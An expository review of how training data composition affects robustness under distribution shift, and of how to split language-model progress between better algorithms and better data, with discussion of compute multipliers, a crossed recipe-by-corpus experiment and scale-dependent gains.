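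Adding training data from a second hospital can make a predictor less accurate, even when it will be used at both hospitals. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four large collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia. For each pair of hospitals, they trained one network on the first hospital's X-rays and another on X-rays from both. They then tested both networks on new X-rays from the two hospitals and recorded accuracy on the worst of four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, and in 51% of cases when they kept the total number of X-rays fixed.

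They argue that pooling can hurt because it makes the hospital a spurious feature. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in one collection and 1.3% in another, so in the pooled data an X-ray from the first is about five times as likely to show pneumonia. Recognising the hospital therefore helps predict the label, although it doesn't help identify which patients within a hospital are ill. Networks recognise hospitals easily, sometimes even ones they never trained on. In 37 of the 47 cases where pooling hurt, accuracy rose for patients whose hospital correctly predicted their label and fell for the others.

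Harm was more common when the added hospital had a smaller share of sick patients. Part of the damage may simply come from this lower base rate, which by itself makes a classifier flag fewer people. Changing the decision threshold would fix that, but it wouldn't stop the network from using the hospital as a clue to whether a patient is sick. Balancing the share of sick patients across hospitals often helped, though in some cases training on the balanced data gave worse results than training on one hospital alone.

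Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing sources of web images did less harm when training CLIP. They trained models on 15 million captioned images from YFCC, on 15 million from LAION, and on half of each. On renditions and sketches, the mixture's effective robustness fell between those of the two sources and shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions. Training on all 30 million images gave the same intermediate robustness.

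This result concerns effective robustness, so the larger mixture may still have been more accurate. Among the six sources compared, Shutterstock did best on sketches, and RedCaps, a collection of Reddit pictures, was the most robust on objects in unusual positions. Someone who knows the deployment domain should favour the source that suits it, but a mixture may still be a useful hedge when the domain is unknown.

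### More examples or more domains

A developer who can't collect data in the deployment domain may still be able to choose between more examples from familiar domains and a few examples from new ones. A rough model shows why the choice matters. Suppose each training domain pushes the learned rule off course by a random amount with variance $\tau^2$, and each example adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With $M$ domains and $K$ examples from each, the variance of the average is

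$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{MK}.$$

Only increasing $M$ reduces the first term. With the invented values $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 25$, 8 domains with 50 examples each give 0.19. Adding 1,200 examples from the same 8 domains lowers this to 0.14, while adding 1,200 from 24 new domains lowers it to 0.05.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested this choice with real robots. People used hand-held grippers to demonstrate tasks such as pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its mat. They recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place. The researchers trained robots on subsets of these recordings and scored the robots in 8 new places with new objects.

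The gap between a robot's score and a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of places. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place, or 400 for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. Using several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference with 16.

With 32 places and 50 demonstrations in each, robots succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials on four tasks. For two of the tasks, four people collected all the data in one afternoon. But the fitted law predicts that raising the score on the mouse task from 0.93 to 0.99 would take 1,191 places instead of 32. That prediction extends a line through six points to 37 times the largest number tested, so it could easily be wrong.

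Just 32 places were enough partly because of the algorithm, which used a vision network already trained on a large collection of images. Without that pretraining, the data from those places would have been almost useless. On the pouring task, the score was 0.90 with the pretrained network and 0.03 with the same architecture trained from scratch on the robot data.

Training on more domains helps most when the new domain resembles some mixture of them. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that when the shift is large enough, error may not fall at all as the training set grows.

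### What pretraining cannot repair

Pretraining is the most common way to use data from other domains, and its benefits are uneven. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 55 pretrained image models with 78 trained only on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on sketches. On Recht and colleagues' second ImageNet test set, none had more than 1.8 points, although one had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

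They explain the difference with logistic regression. Suppose a predictor has one weight for each of two inputs, and the second input is always zero in the fine-tuning data. Training changes a weight only through examples in which its input isn't zero, so the second weight keeps its value from pretraining. The first weight ends up at the value that fits the fine-tuning data best, wherever it started. Pretraining therefore determines how the predictor handles kinds of input absent from the fine-tuning data, and has no lasting effect on how it handles the rest. If the fine-tuning data contain a spurious feature, the predictor learns to use it regardless of pretraining.

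This theorem doesn't have to hold for neural networks, because developers rarely train them until the starting point stops mattering. Cohen-Wang and colleagues still found results consistent with it. When they altered ImageNet so that a colour tint was correlated with the label in training but not in testing, pretraining gave almost no effective robustness. It gave a lot when the tint appeared only in testing, or when they turned the test pictures upside down.

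This seems to conflict with Wiles and colleagues, who found that pretraining was the most consistent remedy when rare types of case become common. The likely reason is that they measured accuracy, which pretraining can raise both before and after a shift without adding any effective robustness.

In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. Fine-tuning CLIP on CelebA to classify hair colour gave hardly more effective robustness than training from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built a set of 64 pictures from photographs of women, pairing each with a copy in which only the hair colour was different, so nothing else could predict the label. Fine-tuning on these 64 pictures gave high accuracy and much better robustness than fine-tuning on the whole of CelebA, whose training set is about 2,500 times as large. The small set contained no men, and the model relied on pretraining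 to handle them. Models trained from scratch on such edited pictures were also robust, but needed many more of them to become accurate.

### Data efficiency and exposure to shift

If 64 pictures can be enough, developers may stop collecting large datasets. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, argue that this could make deployed systems more fragile. A developer who needs a large dataset to reach acceptable accuracy will usually collect some unusual cases too. With a more data-efficient algorithm, meaning one that performs better with the same data, a developer can reach that accuracy with a small dataset. That developer may never see the unusual cases, in training or in testing, and may deploy the system anyway. Tucker and colleagues present this only as a possibility and did not measure it.

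The argument is weaker than it looks if the small dataset is a random sample from the same source. In one of their own models, greater efficiency multiplies the worth of every example by a constant. Suppose that constant is 20, so that 500 examples are now worth as much as 10,000 were before, and that 0.5% of cases are of a rare type (invented figures). The developer has 2.5 rare examples on average instead of 50, but each is worth 20 times as much. The predictor should therefore handle the rare type about as well as before, unless the sample contains no rare examples, which has an 8% chance of happening. Miller and colleagues likewise found that models trained on small random subsets of CIFAR-10 were no more fragile than others with the same in-distribution accuracy.

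A better learning algorithm doesn't make test cases more informative. A test set of 2,000 contains about 10 of the rare cases, but if the developer cuts it to 100, there is a 61% chance that it contains none. Tucker and colleagues' advice to deliberately include poorly represented inputs in the evaluation is therefore sound even if the predictor is no worse.

The danger is greater if efficiency changes where the data come from. A company that once needed records from 20 hospitals might now manage with one, and accuracy on held-out records from that hospital would not show whether the model fails elsewhere. But the same efficiency makes it cheaper to visit many places briefly, as the robot researchers did, or to build by hand a small dataset that avoids a known bias. If data from extra hospitals would introduce a shortcut, a developer who can do without them may also end up with a safer system.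 Tucker and colleagues don't account for this, because they assume that adding data always improves performance.

Learning curves alone are not enough to predict which of these options developers will choose, because the choice also depends on their budgets and on how buyers check the product. Researchers could investigate this by comparing medical classifiers built before and after pretrained networks became common, measuring how many sites supplied training data and how accurate the classifiers are at hospitals that supplied none.

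## Algorithms and data in the progress of language models

With the same computing power, developers can train a much better language model today than they could in 2019. Researchers have usually called this improvement "algorithmic progress", but much of it may come from better training text. Measuring the two separately is hard because the result depends on the test, the baseline and the amount of computing power.

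### The compute multiplier

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a training run. Let $C_B(s)$ be the number of FLOP a baseline method needs to reach a score $s$, and $C_A(s)$ the number an improved method needs. The compute multiplier is

$$m(s) = \frac{C_B(s)}{C_A(s)}.$$

With a multiplier of 2, a developer can spend $5 million to reach a score that used to cost $10 million. The definition doesn't depend on what was improved, so a new optimiser and a new corpus can both have a multiplier of 2. This puts algorithms and data in the same unit, but it also makes them easy to confuse.

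Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the best-known estimate of the total. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored by their loss on standard collections of text, and fitted a formula of the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}t}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $t$ the time in years. The exponential factors express the assumption that the same number of parameters or tokens gives a lower loss each year. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

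Any improvement other than a larger $N$ or $D$ counts towards the effect of time, including cleaner text, which Ho and colleagues list among the improvements. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later wrote in a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. He prefers "software progress", which covers both algorithms and data.

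### Bias in estimates from published models

The formula also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the result, because developers choose how much data to use partly according to how good their methods are. If those with the best methods use less data because they can stay ahead with less, data will look less useful than they are, and the fit will attribute too much of the improvement to time. If they also have the most data, the bias is reversed.

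Whitfill simulated both situations using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' collection. The true rate of progress in the simulations was 45% a year, but the estimated rate was 93% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress is biased upwards. The exponent $\beta$ is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. At a ninth of the original rate, the compute needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months (our calculation). Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

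Comparing individual models avoids the formula but can give absurd rates. According to Ho's post, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. The published estimates he collected for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess for all training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

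### The case for data

In 2025, Beren Millidge argued that most of this progress is really progress in data. As Ho's post for Epoch AI recounts, developers have moved from barely curated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, chosen to suit the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend a lot on data, and Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

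The architectures, meanwhile, have changed much less. Qwen3, from 2025, has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2, from 2023, but is far more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training included a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and question answering. Qwen3's data cover more of the distribution on which people judge models. Llama 2 may still predict obscure forum posts from 2008 better, but people rarely test models on such text.

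The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from data, because Qwen3 was also trained on more data than Llama 2. The argument rests largely on Millidge's experience in the field.

Synthetic data also create an accounting problem, because some of them come from larger models. Ho's post gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from the larger model BERT and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That is a multiplier of about 33 for someone who already has BERT, but training both models takes 103% of BERT's compute.

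### Recipes crossed with corpora

A direct test is to train old and new algorithms on old and new data with equal compute. An experiment published in September 2026 did this for pre-training, using seven model recipes (learning algorithms) and seven public corpora, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo-2's. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

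The researchers trained models with $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. For each combination and compute budget, they chose the model size that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. They kept the tokenizer and context length the same throughout.

Loss couldn't be used to compare the corpora, because a model has an advantage on text from the corpus it was trained on. Every model was instead scored on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

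| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier at $10^{19}$ FLOP | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |

Data accounts for about two thirds of the total progress (our calculation). Multipliers combine by multiplication, so it makes more sense to compare them in doublings. The data multiplier of 12.0 is 3.6 doublings, and the model multiplier of 3.7 is 1.9. The ratio of the multipliers, 3.24, overstates data's relative contribution.

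A rougher comparison also favours data. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open model, cost about $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold reduction might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the hardware and 8 from better data. He chose these guesses to match the known total, so they only weakly support the experiment's result.

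### The test decides what counts as better data

One of the newer corpora, The Pile, did much worse than OpenWebText in the experiment. The Pile combines 22 sources, including computer code, scientific papers, patents and legal opinions. The OLMES questions are in ordinary English prose, and much of what a model learns from patents or code may not help with them. The researchers suggested this explanation and expected very different multipliers on tests of coding or problem-solving.

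A small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in compute. In an invented example, a model gains 2 points on any test whenever its training compute doubles. If a new corpus raises the score on prose questions by 6 points, its compute multiplier on those questions is $2^{6/2} = 8$. If it lowers the score on coding questions by 2 points, its multiplier on those is $2^{-2/2} = 0.5$. On a test with equal shares of both kinds of question, the average gain is 2 points and the multiplier is 2, which is as correct a measurement of the corpus as the other two.

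The newest corpora may have an advantage on a test like OLMES because their makers often train a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model's performance, which they usually measure with similar benchmarks. FineWeb-Edu, the educational corpus used for nanochat, similarly had its largest advantage on exam questions in *LLMs on the Line*. This is a real improvement for someone who wants a model to answer such questions, but a multiplier of 12.0 may not hold for a model that will draft patents.

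The measured value of algorithms also depends on the test. The GPT-NeoX recipe scored lower than the older GPT-2 recipe on OLMES at $10^{19}$ FLOP, although it had a lower loss on held-out FineWeb-Edu text. The researchers thought the difference on OLMES might be noise.

### Whether the two gains are independent

The researchers concluded that the gains from data and from recipes were mostly independent, so developers didn't need a particular corpus to benefit from a better recipe. They based this on an additive model of the scores from all 49 combinations at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, which predicted each score as an overall average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus. The model explained 88% of the variance.

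That figure is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, as an invented example with four scores shows.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 30 | 40 |
| New recipe | 33 | 40 |

The new recipe adds 3 points with the old data and nothing with the new data, so its value depends entirely on the data. Yet an additive model explains 97% of the variance, because the data's large effect accounts for most of it. In the real experiment, an additive model fits so many separate effects that it would explain 25% of the variance on average even if all 49 scores were random noise. The researchers trained only one model for each combination, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining 12% is noise and how much is interaction.

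If the gains were independent in terms of compute, switching to both the new recipe and the new data would give a multiplier of $12.0 \times 3.7 \approx 44$. The researchers measured the joint improvement directly at 1.57 times a year, which compounds over six years to $1.57^6 \approx 15$, about a third of 44 (our calculation).

Because of this difference, the share of credit given to algorithms and to data depends on which change is counted first. Order also mattered when splitting a fall in accuracy between two causes.

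| Order | Credit to data | Credit to recipe | Data's share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.1 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Average of the two orders | 7.0 | 2.2 | 72% |

Changing the data produces a larger gain than changing the recipe in either order, but only slightly larger if the recipe changes first. On these figures, a developer who already has the 2025 corpus would gain only 1.25 from switching to the 2025 recipe.

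The gap between 15 and 44 has several possible explanations, and the published figures don't show which is right. It could be noise, since the product falls to 26 with each separate rate at the bottom of its one-standard-deviation range, and the joint multiplier rises to 20 with the joint rate at the top of its range. The scores could also be additive while the compute savings are not. To show a multiplier of 44, the newest combination would have to match the oldest one with only $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. That is near the bottom of the tested range, where scores may rise more slowly with compute because models are close to guessing. Finally, better data and better recipes might partly solve the same problems, so that having one reduces the need for the other.

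### Gains that grow with scale

The largest models in this experiment used $10^{19}$ FLOP, and an algorithm's multiplier can be quite different with more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a modern transformer and an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, on the same web text and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The transformer's multiplier was 6.3 at about $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 at about $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP.

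A multiplier grows with compute when the two learning curves have different slopes. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is $a\,C^{-\alpha}$ for the transformer and $b\,C^{-\beta}$ for the LSTM, where $C$ is training compute. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}} \propto C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

If the exponents are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale, and the gain is called scale-independent. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the gain is scale-dependent and keeps growing with compute as long as both power laws hold. In a revised version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.093 and 0.067. The multiplier then grows as $C^{0.39}$, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute.

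Large models use far more compute than these experiments did. On logarithmic scales, a line through the two measured multipliers reaches roughly 14,000 at $10^{23}$ FLOP. That extends the line by a factor of more than three million in compute, so a small error in one measurement greatly changes the result. The next table keeps the first multiplier at 6.3 and varies the second (our calculations).

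| Multiplier at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP | Growth per tenfold compute | Multiplier at $10^{23}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 3,300 |
| 26 (as measured) | 2.6 | 14,000 |
| 34 | 3.1 | 58,000 |

The revised version changes the two measurements to 7.9 and 29, and the same method then gives about 9,000. It also estimates total progress by 2023 at 3,360, which falls to 485 if the gap between the exponents is 25% smaller and rises to 35,860 if the gap is 25% larger. The original version gave a total of 6,930, reasonably close to the 22,000 that the paper attributes to Ho and colleagues. Given how widely these estimates vary, the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

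The experiments are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers took years to learn how best to scale transformers, while few have studied how to scale LSTMs.

### Progress without new algorithms

If an algorithm's efficiency gain grows with scale, a developer can appear to make algorithmic progress without changing the algorithm. Suppose a company adopts the transformer once and then only buys more compute. Its models become more efficient every year relative to an LSTM with the same loss, but not relative to the company's first transformer recipe.

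In a similar case, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The multiplier grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2 relative to an ordinary transformer, which is their estimate of the gain from a mixture of experts. Both baselines are legitimate, but only the second shows whether the company has found anything new.

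In the original version of the paper, total progress over the LSTM by 2025 was 21,400-fold. Two scale-dependent changes made up 91% of it, measured in doublings: the switch to transformers and a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

That second change shows that algorithms can be hard to separate from data. Under the earlier rule, from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, developers spent most of any extra compute on larger models. The Chinchilla rule, from 2022, increases model size and data about equally. Using the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' work, we calculate that a budget of $10^{23}$ FLOP calls for about 75 billion training tokens under the first rule and 1.1 trillion under the second. The change counts as algorithmic because it is a better way to use compute, but a developer can benefit from it only by finding about 15 times as much text.

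Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested had small effects that did not combine as expected. They removed four later improvements from a modern transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.43 for the four together, but the measured gain was only 1.33. This resembles the difference between 44 and 15 in the recipe-by-corpus experiment, although here all the changes were to the algorithm.

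If compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the total gain would have been 155 instead of 21,400, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which discusses the paper. Progress at a fixed small scale seems to have been real but much slower. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small model to a set loss on web text as fast as possible. Its records, together with earlier work on GPT-2, imply savings of about 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026 with the data held fixed. This rate is higher than the 1.24 times a year for recipes in the crossed experiment, but the competitors optimised for a single target, and some of their tricks may not work on larger models.

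Gundlach and colleagues varied only algorithms and scored them by loss on one corpus, so their results don't contradict Millidge's argument. Better data might have little effect on that loss but greatly improve scores on exam questions. In an online discussion of Millidge's argument, *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, one of the paper's co-authors says the paper doesn't show that data account for the remaining gap in progress, or for improvements in capabilities more broadly.

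### What small experiments may miss

The results for both recipes and data could change at the scale of leading models. According to Forethought's notes, today's largest training runs use $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten million times the largest compute budget in the crossed experiment.

The data multiplier might shrink as compute grows. A small model can't learn everything in a large corpus, so removing the least useful pages helps it. A large model can learn from more of those pages, and strict filtering may leave so little text that it has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought's notes cite *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering helps less as compute grows and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

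Some evidence also suggests that large data multipliers persist well beyond $10^{19}$ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues (2024) of training runs with $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. Most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, but Li and colleagues reported a tenfold gain for their own filtered dataset. These runs were far smaller than the largest ones today, and a dataset's makers may know best how to present it favorably.

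The multiplier for model recipes might grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 from mixtures of experts, but Forethought's notes cite two later studies with larger estimates. One found a gain of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, and in both the gain increased with compute. The crossed experiment might therefore undervalue some of the most valuable algorithmic work.

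Much of that work also doesn't show up in a compute multiplier measured at small scale. As developers train larger models on more chips, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and chips can spend much of their time waiting for data. Changes that prevent these problems save little or no compute in a small run without them. The people who ran the crossed experiment thought that the main contribution of model research may have been making it possible to use more compute. A method that makes a run with $10^{25}$ FLOP possible has no finite multiplier relative to one that fails at that size.

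Tuning adds uncertainty in both cases. A recipe can look poor because someone chose the wrong learning rate, and good settings for a small model may be bad for a large one. In the crossed experiment, the researchers mainly tuned the peak learning rate and warned that the true uncertainty about the recipe multipliers was larger than their error bars. Ho calls for experiments like Gundlach and colleagues' with more compute, and for experiments that also measure the gains from data and post-training.

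### When data are the scarce resource

A compute multiplier is useful when compute is the main constraint. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies training with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. It limits training to 200 million tokens and compares recipes by the loss they would approach as compute increased. A recipe's value can then be expressed as a data multiplier, the factor by which it reduces the text needed to reach a given loss.

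Under these conditions it can be worth training several models and combining their predictions, for example two models with 300 million parameters each instead of one with 600 million. Running several models takes more compute than running just one of them, but the researchers trained a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate eight combined models, and it kept 83% of their improvement over the best single model of its size.

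If new text becomes scarce, algorithms like these could become more valuable even if their compute multipliers are poor. The fitted curves suggest that the data savings persist as the number of tokens grows, but this too is an extrapolation from small experiments. Small collections of excellent text could also become more valuable, because a better algorithm could learn more from them.

### Reinforcement learning and its environments

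The experiments described so far measured only pre-training, while many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. Developers supply environments that provide the tasks and check the results. An environment might be a copy of a shopping website or a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Ho's post counts environments among the data on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars.

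Environments resemble training data because they determine which tasks the model practises. But the examples come from the model's own attempts, so the training distribution also depends on how capable the model already is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a developer allows 64 attempts at a task. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least once, so it will probably learn nothing from the task. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance. The environment is therefore much more useful to the second model, even if both are trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm.

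Reinforcement learning may become more valuable with scale. Forethought's notes report that small models seem to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, but describe the evidence as suggestive. Forethought knows of no study that gives a clean relation between compute and the multiplier for reinforcement learning, of the kind Gundlach and colleagues sought for pre-training. Epoch AI's post cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which learned to work through problems before answering, had a multiplier of about 10 on tests of science and mathematics. That figure combines the effects of the algorithm and the environments.

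Dividing the credit for progress between algorithms and environments would require testing each algorithm in each environment, and repeating the comparison on several pretrained models, because the pretrained model affects how much a learner can gain from either. If new environments improve a strong model more than a new algorithm does, the same may not hold for a weak model.

How much a model gains from environments depends on how well its skills transfer to tasks it hasn't practised. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI systems will need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Its author ended up sceptical that this would stop progress from accelerating. Developers need far fewer environments than there are jobs if practice at one job helps with many others. Otherwise,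 each new job needs its own data, and better performance on familiar tasks is only weak evidence of better performance on the rest. Forethought's earlier notes suggest that the main value of reinforcement learning probably comes from this kind of transfer, but their author knows of no clear, publicly proposed way to measure it.
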